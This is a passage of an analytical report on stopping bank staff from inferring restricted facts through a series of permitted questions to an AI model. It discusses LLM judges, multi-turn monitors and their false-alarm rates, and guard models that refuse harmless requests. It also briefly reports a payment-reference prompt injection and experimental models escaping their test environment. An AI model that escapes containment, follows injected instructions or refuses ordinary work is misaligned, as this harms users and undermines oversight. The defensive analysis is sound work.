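Judging a complete log can also be hard. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the only available test is whether a particular combination of messages is harmful, an exact check can take exponentially many tests. But these are worst cases, and a model with labelled data could efficiently learn the example used for their result about records. Experiments are needed to show how well models do in practice.

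### What the judging model reads

Liu and colleagues' SafeNLIDB gives a model a description of the database's tables, the security rules in ordinary language, the user's earlier questions with the queries they produced, and the new question. The model decides whether an answer would break a rule. If it would, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model writes the query.

At Northmere, one rule might be that a relationship manager must not learn what a colleague's client owes, "directly or by calculation". The history would contain a query for the total loans of the manager's four restaurant clients, and the new question would call for the branch total. The model has to detect that the branch total covers those four clients and very few others. The row-by-row audit detects this reliably by algebra. A language model may miss it, but it can apply rules that nobody has translated into rows and columns.

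In this design, the model does not receive the earlier answers or the balances, so its refusals cannot reveal them. But a rule that named Penhale could lead the model to refuse harmless questions about the company, which would give the trader a hint. Northmere should therefore write rules that cover every unannounced deal without naming any.

### Tests on database questions

SecureSQL, a benchmark that Song and colleagues published in 2024, has 932 samples from 57 databases. Some samples ask for restricted data directly, some allow the user to infer it, some reveal it when combined with a fact the user already knows, and others are safe. The samples average only 1.15 exchanges, so the benchmark mostly tests single questions.

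Liu and colleagues built ShieldSQL, a test set of question sequences. It has 540 conversations about 455 databases. Some conversations are safe, and the rest cover nine types of attack. Several of the attacks use arithmetic that database researchers described in the 1970s, such as subtracting one group from another. A language model generated the conversations, and four computer science students checked them and kept only the correct ones.

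The researchers compared existing models with two small models that they had trained for the task. These are the shares that GPT-4o and the better small model, based on Llama 3 8B, judged correctly:

| Test | GPT-4o | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldSQL, all conversations | 79.1% | 84.6% |
| ShieldSQL, safe conversations | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| ShieldSQL, inference from totals | 50.0% | 80.0% |
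| SecureSQL, all samples | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| SecureSQL, safe questions | 45.5% | 79.1% |
| SecureSQL, direct requests | 88.2% | 45.0% |

The trained model did better overall than GPT-4o on both tests, but for different reasons. On ShieldSQL, it caught more attacks but wrongly refused more safe conversations (15.7%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o). On SecureSQL, GPT-4o blocked more than half of the safe questions and 81% of another group, apparently harmless questions that resemble attacks. The trained model let most of those through, but it also allowed more than half of the direct requests for restricted data. A gate would stop many direct requests anyway, so this weakness might matter less at a bank than it did in the test.

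The result for inference from totals is closest to the relationship manager's case. The percentages imply that ShieldSQL has only about 30 conversations of this type, so the trained model's lead is nine conversations.

Training improved the small model, which had classified only 52.4% of ShieldSQL correctly beforehand, little better than chance. Liu and colleagues trained it on 28,883 artificial examples in which a written analysis of the risk came before the query. When they left out the written analysis, accuracy fell to 68.1%. The training examples came from the same process as ShieldSQL, so the model was trained on the types of attack in the test. Questions from a bank's own staff might look quite different.

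Adding a second model as a guard did not solve the problem. In one design, the guard received the correct query and looked for leaks. Four versions of this design, all using open models, refused 73% to 90% of ShieldSQL's safe conversations.

Most methods also got worse as conversations lengthened, although the trained model still performed well. The average ShieldSQL conversation had only 1.95 exchanges, so the test does not show how a model would handle a month of one employee's questions.

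### Evidence from 2026

GPT-4o is now an old model, and there appears to be no published test of current models on inference across several database questions. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test newer models on 21,502 questions with roles attached, but they check only whether each query stays within the permitted tables and columns. If someone worked out a forbidden salary from permitted figures for hourly pay and hours worked, their benchmark would not count it as a leak. They leave that problem to future work.

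In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested monitors on whole conversations, though not on database queries. They generated 1,200 conversations of eight user messages each. Half built up to something harmful, such as a profile of a private person, and the other half were harmless but covered matching topics.

One monitor used a fixed formula based on how far the conversation had moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information had accumulated, and whether the assistant was refusing less often. When set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini, reading the full transcripts, separated the two kinds perfectly.

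That perfect score probably overstates the model's ability. In the conversations about gathering personal details, the harmful versions concerned fictional people and the harmless ones concerned historical figures such as Marie Curie, so a model could tell them apart by the names alone. Another model, Llama Guard 3, also scored almost perfectly on a paraphrased version of the test. On conversations that included attacks written by people, it scored 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the same conversations. A bank could not have predicted from the artificial test which model would do well on them.

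### Why almost every alert is false

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) reports in its introduction that a detector caught 96% of multi-turn attacks while flagging 5% of harmless conversations, but its results table gives a detection rate of 75% at the same false-alarm rate. The test conversations were made up in the laboratory, and some of the paper's citations point to the wrong works. The 96% figure is useful here only as a generous assumption.

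Suppose that staff at a large bank hold 500,000 conversations with the assistant each day, and ten of them are hostile. A monitor with the claimed rates would raise 9.6 real alerts on an average day. It would also raise about 25,000 false ones, because 5% of 499,990 is 24,999.5. The chance that any given alert is real is

$$\frac{10\times 0.96}{10\times 0.96+499{,}990\times 0.05}\approx\frac{1}{2{,}600}$$

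If each alert took five minutes to review, the bank would need about 260 full-time reviewers. They would go through thousands of innocent conversations for every hostile one and might well start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

Catching all ten hostile conversations would hardly help, since one alert in 2,500 would then be real. With the 75% detection rate from the results table, it would be one in 3,300. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

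| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alerts, if detection stays at 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1 in 520 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1 in 53 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 1 in 6 |

Detection will probably fall below 96%, because reducing false alarms usually means requiring stronger evidence before raising an alert. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that, of three jailbreak filters given 1,805 harmless prompts, Llama Guard rejected 1.83%, GradSafe 0.17% and JBShield 0.06%. The paper attributes the two lower rates to more permissive rules. If a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% caught only half of the hostile conversations, about one alert in 100 would be real and five attacks a day would go unnoticed.

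Very low false-alarm rates are also difficult to measure. JBShield's 0.06% came from a single wrongly flagged prompt, and its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. GPT-4o-mini raised no false alarms in 120 harmless conversations, but its true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or 12,500 false alarms a day at this bank. To be reasonably sure that a monitor's rate is below 0.01%, the bank would have to run it on about 30,000 ordinary conversations without one false alarm. The bank could do this with its own logs before acting on any alerts.

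### A second review

The bank could send every alert to a slower, more careful check. If that check cleared 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, about 250 false alerts and eight or nine real ones would remain. One alert in 30 would then be real, and three people could review them all.

The 99% estimate is optimistic if the second check is another language model reading the same transcript, since that model may flag the same innocent conversations. If the second check cleared only 80% of the false alarms, 5,000 would remain and one alert in 580 would be real.

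A check that uses different evidence is likely to be more useful. For an alert about the relationship manager, software could check whether she has an open credit application that needs the branch total. For the trader who asked about Penhale, it could look for recent orders in Penhale shares. Neither check proves anything, but an honest employee whose questions look suspicious will usually have no unusual trades.

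A bank should also compare each person's questions with those of others in the same role. Balashov and colleagues use the similarity between successive questions as one sign of an attack, because ordinary users often change the subject. But a financial-crime investigator's normal work may include asking twenty closely related, increasingly narrow questions in a row to trace a payment.

### Responses short of blocking

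Most alerts concern honest staff, so the usual response should be one they can tolerate. Mishra and colleagues recommend first warning the user and asking what they are trying to do. If the risk remains, the system can prompt the user to log in again, restrict which documents it searches, or switch to a more cautious model. It ends the conversation only as a last resort, and then saves a record for auditors.

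Logging in again takes a few seconds. It may stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's session but not their phone, though it won't stop a dishonest employee.

A business reason is more useful if software can check it. Northmere could ask the manager to select the credit application she is working on, then confirm that it exists and is assigned to her. A typed explanation is much weaker evidence, though a reviewer can still compare it later with the work she did. Like a refusal, a request for a reason could hint at a secret, so Northmere should apply a published rule to everyone, such as asking for a reason whenever someone requests a third total about the same industry within a month.

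Northmere could hold an answer until a reviewer has looked at it, but only if the question can wait, which it can't when a client is on the telephone. The bank could not do this 25,000 times a day, so delay makes sense only for the few alerts that remain after a second review. A delay can be enough to protect information about a takeover that the companies will announce on Monday, but information about a client's debt may need protection for years.

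The assistant could also give a less exact answer. *Contextual Candour* (2026) trains models to give people with less authority a more general reply instead of a refusal. Its models disclosed an appropriate amount in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods. The training adjusts answers to a person's authority, so using it to respond to a suspicious history would be a new application. If the manager learned only that the branch had lent restaurants between £10 million and £15 million, she could infer only that the Lantern owed between £0.5 million and £5.5 million. She could narrow that range with further answers, as with any rounded figure.

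Finally, the assistant can answer at once and the bank can review the conversation afterwards. This does not prevent the leak, but it lets the bank limit the damage, for instance by stopping the trader from dealing in Penhale shares until someone has spoken to him.

### Limits on the number of questions

A daily quota is easy to enforce and needs no judgement from a model. It would slow the search for the Leeds lawyer's balance, which took 24 counts, and it would limit a software agent that sends hundreds of queries. But the relationship manager needed only two answers to work out what the Lantern owed, so a quota low enough to stop her would make the assistant useless to everybody.

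It is more precise to limit how much a person learns about each subject. *PlanTwin* (2026), a system that restricts what a cloud-based model learns about local data, gives every type of detail a cost according to how much it helps to identify something. For an object *o*, it allows a new disclosure only if

$$B(o)+\Delta(o)\le\tau(o)$$

where *B* is the cost of everything disclosed so far, Δ is the cost of the new details and τ is the limit.

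At Northmere, a client's city might count for 1 point, their profession for 2 and the month they joined for 3, with a limit of 5 points per client. A manager who had asked for a client's city and profession would have used 3 points, so the system would refuse to tell her the month. Asking for the city again would use no points, and neither would asking about the credit policy. The limit should be the same for every client, because a lower limit for clients under investigation would reveal the investigation.

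*PlanTwin* does not present this rule as a full guarantee. The rule assigns each piece of information a fixed number of points in advance and adds them up, even when the pieces reveal more together than separately. The notice about Project Heron and the expenses entry for Penhale might each count for 1 point, although together they reveal a takeover.

### The privacy of monitored staff

A monitor of this kind reads everything employees ask, including questions about personal matters. A series of questions about sick pay, part-time work and pensions could reveal an illness that someone has not mentioned to their manager. The bank could exclude HR questions from monitoring, since they are unlikely to help anyone reconstruct a client's debt.

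False alarms add to the intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest employee who has five conversations a day would trigger about five alerts a month. If managers could see those alerts, they might distrust people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers could work with staff numbers instead of names until a second review confirmed a reason to investigate.

The monitor also brings together information that the bank otherwise keeps apart. An investigator's conversations may mention SARs, and a merger adviser's may name the target of a bid. Anyone who reviews an alert on these conversations could learn the same facts, so reviewers need permission to see the material in the conversations they read. Northmere might need one reviewer for deal teams and another for financial crime, each unable to open the other's alerts.

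Mishra and colleagues warn that using an outside company's model as the judge means sending that company full transcripts. A bank can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, and SafeNLIDB's trained models are small enough for that.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the transcripts. A sequence of questions spread over a long period is visible only in a long history, but each extra month of storage exposes more of employees' questions and increases the harm if someone steals the transcripts. The bank could keep full conversations for a few weeks and, after that, only a list of the restricted subjects each person had asked about. The list would be less intrusive but might omit details that later turn out to matter.

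## Whether a bank's controls must cover sequences of questions

A monitor that reads everyone's conversations is costly and intrusive, and most of its alerts are false, so a bank needs a strong reason to run one. The argument for controlling question sequences has four premises:

1. Some of a bank's duties protect facts, not only the documents that state them.
2. A check on single requests controls only what each answer contains.
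3. Permitted answers can together reveal a protected fact.
4. An AI assistant makes it much cheaper to collect those answers than it was by hand.

If all four are true, the argument concludes, the bank's controls must take account of sequences.

Few people would dispute that checking requests one at a time controls only individual answers. The Leeds lawyer's balance and the Penhale takeover were both revealed by answers that Northmere's gate was right to allow. A bank can take account of sequences without recording anyone's questions, for instance by releasing only totals that it has checked as a set. The main disputes are about what the law protects, how much difference an assistant makes, and what "must" can mean when perfect control is impossible.

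### Information about takeovers

The section of US law reproduced in OpenJurist's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information* requires every investment adviser to have written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of MNPI. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves, have had a matching duty since 1988, according to Mondaq's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer for Failure to Protect Against Insider Trading by Employees*. Both duties cover information in any form, so a trader who overhears the merger adviser naming Penhale in a lift has learned the same protected fact as one who opens the adviser's file.

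The wording leaves open whether a conclusion drawn from permitted facts also counts. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has EU and UK versions, is only a little clearer. It defines inside information as information that is precise, unpublished, directly or indirectly connected with a company or its securities, and likely to have a significant effect on their price. The definition does not depend on how someone obtained the information, but the regulation's introduction says that research based on public data should not automatically count as inside information.

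The trader's guess about Penhale falls between these two positions. He used the staff calendar, which is not public, so his conclusion rests on more than ordinary research. But he was only 80% sure, and a court might not consider that precise enough.

Under the same regulation, Northmere's trading desk may go on dealing in Penhale shares while its merger team knows about the bid, as long as the information barrier effectively ensures that whoever decided to trade did not have the inside information. If the assistant had helped the trader work out the bid, Northmere would find it harder to show that the barrier had worked.

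Securities firms already assume that some information will get past their barriers, so they monitor trades as well as separating files. Practising Law Institute's *Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2026) lists electronic separation, surveillance of trading, signed statements from employees, and restricted and watch lists among the parts of a US barrier. Staff may not freely trade or recommend securities on a restricted list. A watch list is secret, and compliance staff use it to look for suspicious trades without alerting anyone to a possible deal.

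### Customers' data

Data-protection law covers facts about living people, whatever document they appear in. But Crisanto, Currat and colleagues (2026) report in *In data we trust?*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that questions persist about whether an inferred fact, such as the default risk a model assigns to a borrower, counts as new personal data. They add that an official EU advisory group endorsed the view that inferred data are personal data.

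The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2022 case about officials' published declarations of interests. It held that the stricter rules for sensitive data applied to naming an official's partner, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name.

These rules apply to what an organisation does with data, not to what its employees think. If Northmere's assistant reads three permitted files and writes that a client is probably ill, the bank has created a record of a sensitive inference, but if the relationship manager reaches the same conclusion in her head, the bank has only supplied the files. The bank must still keep personal data secure, but the law requires security appropriate to the risk, which does not mean preventing every deduction.

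In the US, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects the private financial information of individual customers. The Act's definition of this information includes lists of people that a bank derives from private account data, even if everything else on the list is public. A list of Harbour Street clients with more than £5 million would therefore count, although it contains no balances. The definition does not address a balance that someone works out by subtracting one total from another.

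According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the rules made under the act require banks to have administrative, technical and physical safeguards. New York's cybersecurity rules require written policies on access controls and data classification. A bank could formally meet such requirements even if its gate checked each request separately.

Most of these laws protect only people, so they do not cover the Lantern, which is a business. In England, Northmere would owe the Lantern a duty of confidence under their contract as bank and customer. That duty covers the customer's affairs, so it protects the size of the debt as well as the loan record.

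### What examiners tell a bank

The clearest rules on derived facts concern confidential supervisory information, which includes examiners' reports on a bank and their letters to it. The Federal Reserve's definition, in eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*, covers "any information derived from or related to such information" and any part of a document that "would reveal" supervisory information, whoever holds the document.

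Suppose Northmere has a New York branch, and Federal Reserve examiners write a report criticising its checks on money laundering. If the assistant paraphrases the report for a manager, the paraphrase is still confidential supervisory information and needs a label as strict as the report's.

A sequence of questions is harder to classify. An employee might learn from three ordinary project files that the branch has hired consultants to review old alerts, moved 40 people into compliance and postponed an acquisition. She could reasonably conclude that the examiners had been unhappy. The definition excludes papers that a bank prepares for its own business purposes, provided they contain no supervisory information. It deals with what a document would reveal, so it applies more naturally to one file that reveals the examiners' criticism than to three that reveal it only when read together.

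Two other US regulators proposed new rules in 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, would define "disclose" as making information available "directly or indirectly", including through inaction that permits access. Its proposal, OCC (2026), would let banks include supervisory information in published statistics only if the statistics did not directly or indirectly disclose anyone's affairs. With this condition, the OCC comes close to recognising the problem with the Leeds totals. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a definition of confidential information that includes "related or derived information", according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026).

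In other respects, both proposals would relax the rules. Banks could, under certain conditions, share supervisory information with affiliates, some service providers and potential merger partners without asking first. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) compares those conditions. With more sharing, more people would hold pieces of the information, and a bank would have more combinations to consider. Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026.

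The first premise is therefore true, but some rules support it more strongly than others. Rules on supervisory information and on SARs expressly cover material that would reveal the protected fact. European data-protection law covers at least some inferences. The rules on MNPI and the contractual duty of confidence protect facts, but it is debatable how far they cover a fact that an employee deduced from permitted answers.

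### What supervisors have asked for

In February 2026, the US Treasury released a risk-management framework for AI in financial services. Two months later, NIST began adapting its own AI framework for critical infrastructure. It also took comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing AI systems. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, writes that the Treasury emphasizes accountability, transparency, resilience and managing risk throughout a system's life.

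Watson also asks whether restrictions on the original data still apply to the new output when an agent combines information from several systems, which is the most important question for sequences. The article does not report an answer from either body. It quotes Nikhil Goel, an engineer at a company that sells AI security software, who wants an agent to include the employee's identity in every request. That would at least let a bank link the questions an employee asks directly to those an agent sends for her.

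Supervisors elsewhere have been similarly general. Crisanto and colleagues found that financial authorities in China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US mostly rely on existing guidance that does not prescribe particular methods. The researchers describe specific expectations for data used in AI as "not yet fully consistent", with early signs of agreement on privacy, quality, security and governance.

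By October 2026, US and European bank regulators were examining AI agents and the safeguards around them (Ofonagoro, *Banks Are Embracing AI*, 2026). Reuters (2026), in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls*, reports that, after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment, several US banks had begun restricting their agents' credentials, separating the agents from critical systems and limiting how long they could keep working.

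Most of these measures limit what an agent can access. A time limit might also reduce how many answers an agent can combine, though that does not seem to be its purpose. None of these developments explicitly requires checks on sequences of permitted answers, so the case for such checks has to rest on the underlying duties.

### The mosaic theory in securities law

Under the mosaic theory, securities law openly allows an analyst to combine public facts with individually unimportant unpublished ones, and to trade or give advice on what they infer, even if it would matter a great deal to investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted this in 2000 when it adopted Regulation FD, a rule that stops companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. A company may still give an analyst a minor detail, even if it unexpectedly lets the analyst work out something important.

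A critic could therefore argue that Northmere has no reason to stop its trader from doing what good analysts do every day. The critic would be right about research, because a bank that treated every combination of published accounts and industry gossip as a leak would obstruct lawful work that makes markets better informed.

But some of the trader's facts came from inside the bank. The travel plans of Northmere's merger team are confidential information that belongs to his employer. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that someone who secretly trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source commits fraud. Whether a hotel booking in Norwich is important enough to count is open to dispute, but a trader would be unwise to assume that the mosaic theory protects him.

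The theory is also limited to whether a person who trades has broken securities law. Northmere has promised its client to keep the bid secret, and it breaks that promise if its own staff can work out the bid, even if none of them ever buys a share. Securities law is irrelevant to protecting customers' data, SARs and examiners' reports.

Northmere can follow the theory by focusing its controls on its own information about deals. It could label the merger team's calendar as a deal file and close it to traders. Traders could still ask about published research, and the trader's estimate of the probability that Penhale was a target would have risen no higher than 7.5%. The gate could enforce this label by checking each request separately, so the bank would have to consider sequences of questions only when choosing the label.

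### Whether assistants make a difference

Long before language models existed, a patient employee could infer restricted information by comparing two reports, reading the staff calendar and talking to people at lunch. If banks managed without sequence controls for decades, adopting an AI assistant may not seem a good reason to introduce them.

The reply depends on how long the questions take. Suppose that before the assistant, a relationship manager had to send each request for a count to the data team, which replied the next working day. The 24 counts that reveal the Leeds lawyer's balance would have taken almost five weeks. If the assistant answers each request in 30 seconds, the same counts take 12 minutes. These times are invented, and a manager with direct access to a database might have been just as quick before, but most relationship managers do not write database queries.

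Under the old arrangement, an analyst who received a fifth slightly different question about rich people in Leeds might have asked what it was for. This worked as an informal security control, though no bank would have listed it as one, and using an assistant instead of an analyst removes it.

Under European data-protection law, whether data identify someone depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time, expense and available technology. Crisanto and colleagues point out that anonymised data must be treated as personal data if new technology makes the people in them identifiable. They cite Latanya Sweeney, who showed in 2002 that matching dates of birth, genders and postal codes in two databases could identify people. An assistant that can search both databases can do this matching for anyone who asks.

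The assistant makes the bank safer in one respect, because it keeps an exact record of every question. An employee who uses it to assemble a restricted fact leaves evidence that she would not leave by asking colleagues over lunch. The fourth premise is plausible as a claim about the effort of collecting answers, but the assistant also makes it easier to discover later what someone collected.

### Incidents in banks so far

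Banks and researchers have mostly reported other kinds of AI-related incidents. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered that customer information, including names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, had gone into an AI application the bank had not approved. Six days later, its parent company, CB Financial Services, disclosed the incident in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and said it considered the incident material because of the amount and sensitivity of the data.

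Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reported that an employee had uploaded the data and that the bank later said it had contacted the vendor before a model could train on them. WSGR Data Advisor describes this as the first such filing to arise from unauthorised use of an AI tool, and presumes that the employee was trying to work more efficiently.

Researchers have also found ways to attack assistants through payment references, the short descriptions that accompany bank transfers. Blue41, a security company, showed in a controlled test that instructions hidden in a payment reference could make a European bank's customer assistant display a fake security message. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a related flaw that let an attacker take over a customer's banking session. The researchers reported it on 13 July, and the bank fixed it two days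 later. Pape's *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (2026) reports that attackers suspected of using AI broke into Korean banks in October, apparently through ordinary security weaknesses.

None of these cases involved an employee combining permitted answers. It is unclear whether any bank has had such a case, and public records are not a reliable way to find out. Uploading data to an outside company leaves a copy in the wrong place, and a hidden instruction produces a strange reply, but a sequence of questions leaves every file in place and only permitted requests in the log. A leak of a single client's debt would also rarely be important enough for a bank to announce to investors.

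The incidents matter for a bank's priorities. A bank that has not stopped staff from pasting customer records into unapproved applications should probably do so before it audits totals. If sequence controls make the approved assistant often refuse ordinary questions or ask for reasons, some employees may turn to an outside one, where the bank can neither block nor log their questions. The controls could then cause a larger leak than they prevent.

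### Relying on logs and discipline

A cheaper policy is to answer permitted questions, keep the logs and punish anyone who misuses what they learn. Banks already trust their employees with a great deal. This policy would also avoid most of a monitor's false alarms, since investigators would look at a conversation only when they had another reason for suspicion.

Whether punishment deters people depends on the chance of getting caught. If a dishonest employee would gain *G* from a leak, would lose *L* if the bank found out, and expects discovery with probability *p*, the threat works only if

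$$pL>G$$

Suppose the trader could make £100,000 from Penhale shares and would lose £1 million in future earnings if the bank dismissed him. The threat of dismissal deters him if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%. A chance that high is realistic for share dealing, because the purchase leaves a record that compliance staff can compare with his questions once the takeover becomes public.

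Other misuse leaves much less evidence. If the relationship manager tells a friend what the Lantern owes, the bank may never hear of it, so *p* is close to zero and a severe penalty makes little difference. Discipline also doesn't deter an outsider with a stolen account, or a software agent that puts a restricted conclusion into a report. The employee who receives that report may not have wanted the information.

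Punishing the employee does not necessarily protect the employer either. In the case Mondaq describes, a broker used a customer's confidential information to buy shares in a company that a private equity firm was acquiring. The SEC charged the broker with insider trading, then separately charged the firm that employed him with failing to maintain adequate policies, and the firm settled.

Logs and discipline are therefore a reasonable main defence where the law targets misuse and the misuse is visible, as with MNPI. They are weaker where the harm happens as soon as someone learns the fact, as with SARs, so for those subjects a bank needs controls that act before the assistant answers.

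### Outside knowledge and pooled answers

Nobody can prevent inference completely, so the strongest objection to a duty to prevent it is that such a duty would make no sense.

People know things the bank has never recorded. Harbour Street's five restaurant borrowers owe an average of £2.4 million. Suppose the Lantern's owner complains to the relationship manager at a party that his loan is £100,000 above the branch's restaurant average. When the assistant later gives her that average for a market report, she learns that the Lantern owes £2.5 million. No auditor could have detected the danger, because no log contains the owner's remark.

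The same trick works with almost any useful answer, because some outside fact would combine with the answer to disclose a secret, and the bank can't rule out that an employee knows that fact. An assistant could avoid the problem entirely only by telling people nothing new. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork published a general version of this argument in 2006.

The other reason is that colleagues can pool their answers. If Northmere audits each manager's questions separately, one manager can get the total for clients A, B and C while another gets the total for A, B, C and D, although the auditor would refuse to give both totals to the same person.

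Northmere could check whether questions from different colleagues are dangerous in combination, but 400 managers form 79,800 pairs and more than ten million groups of three. Treating all the managers as one questioner would avoid checking each group, but the bank would then refuse many harmless questions. This approach would still not cover the merger adviser, the investigator or anyone outside the bank.

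Colleagues who are willing to break the rules can share confidential information directly instead of working it out from the assistant's answers, and no gate or auditor can prevent this. For example, the manager who looks after the Lantern can tell her what it owes, and the merger adviser can tell the trader about Penhale.

That last point weakens the objection, because it applies equally to ordinary access controls. A role check cannot stop an authorised person from repeating a secret, but it is still worth having, because a trader who wants the contents of a deal file then needs a dishonest colleague to disclose them. A control on sequences is worth having for the same reason if it forces someone to find an accomplice or a rare piece of outside knowledge.

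The objection defeats the claim that a bank must prevent every inference, but a bank could still have a duty to make inference difficult, and most of the relevant laws impose a duty of roughly that kind. The US statute on investment advisers requires policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse, taking account of the firm's business. European data-protection law requires security that suits the risk. Even the OCC's broad definition of disclosure concerns what a bank does or fails to do, and it would be hard to blame Northmere for a remark at a party.

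### Limiting the risk to a stated level

"Reasonable" is vague, and a bank could use it to excuse doing nothing. It is better to write down which risks the controls should withstand. For a restricted fact *f*, Northmere might require that for every group *C* of at most *k* employees,

$$P(f\mid \text{answers to }C,\ K)\le\tau$$

Here *K* is the outside knowledge that the bank assumes they have, and τ is the highest acceptable probability that they can assign to the fact. For a balance, the bank could instead set the narrowest range that anyone may work out. For example, it could require that no two managers who pool a year's totals can narrow the balance of a colleague's client to a range of less than £1 million, even if they know every balance in their own books.

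For totals with added noise, Northmere can calculate what each assumption costs. Suppose it wants the combined privacy parameter ε of any colluding group to stay at or below 1 for as long as the balances matter. It has to divide that budget by the size of the largest group it plans for. If a manager spends her whole share on one total, with balances capped at £20 million as before, the typical noise is as follows:

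| Largest group the bank plans for | Budget for each manager | Typical noise | Share of a ten-client total (£84 million) | Share of a 100,000-client total (£840 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £28 million | 34% | 0.0034% |
| 5 | 0.2 | £141 million | 168% | 0.017% |
| 50 | 0.02 | £1.4 billion | 1,680% | 0.17% |
| 400 | 0.0025 | £11.3 billion | 13,500% | 1.3% |

Figures for a very large population remain usable with enough noise to protect against all 400 managers conspiring, but figures for one branch are hardly usable even with noise that assumes no conspiracy. Northmere could reasonably plan for a large conspiracy when it releases national totals, and use fixed reports instead of noise for its branches.

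The bank cannot make such a calculation for documents, but for a combination it knows about, it can choose a rule that still works when traders pool what they have read. If the gate blocks the expenses entry on Penhale only for traders who have read the notice about Project Heron, one trader can read the notice and another can read the entry. Closing the entry to all traders prevents this, although a trader could still get help from someone in another department.

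To cover combinations that nobody has listed, Northmere would have to test the assistant. It could give pairs of trusted employees ordinary trader accounts and a month to work out 30 secrets chosen by an authorised colleague. If they worked out none, the true success rate for similar secrets and similar people could still be about 10%. The figure is crude, but a board can decide whether it is acceptable, and a supervisor can check how the bank arrived at it, which is not possible with a general assurance that the bank takes confidentiality seriously.

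Someone needs to be responsible for revising the assumptions. If an investigation finds that three people pooled their answers, a limit designed for two has not technically failed, but the client's debt has still been revealed. Northmere would then have to decide whether to plan for three, and tell its managers which reports they would lose if it did.
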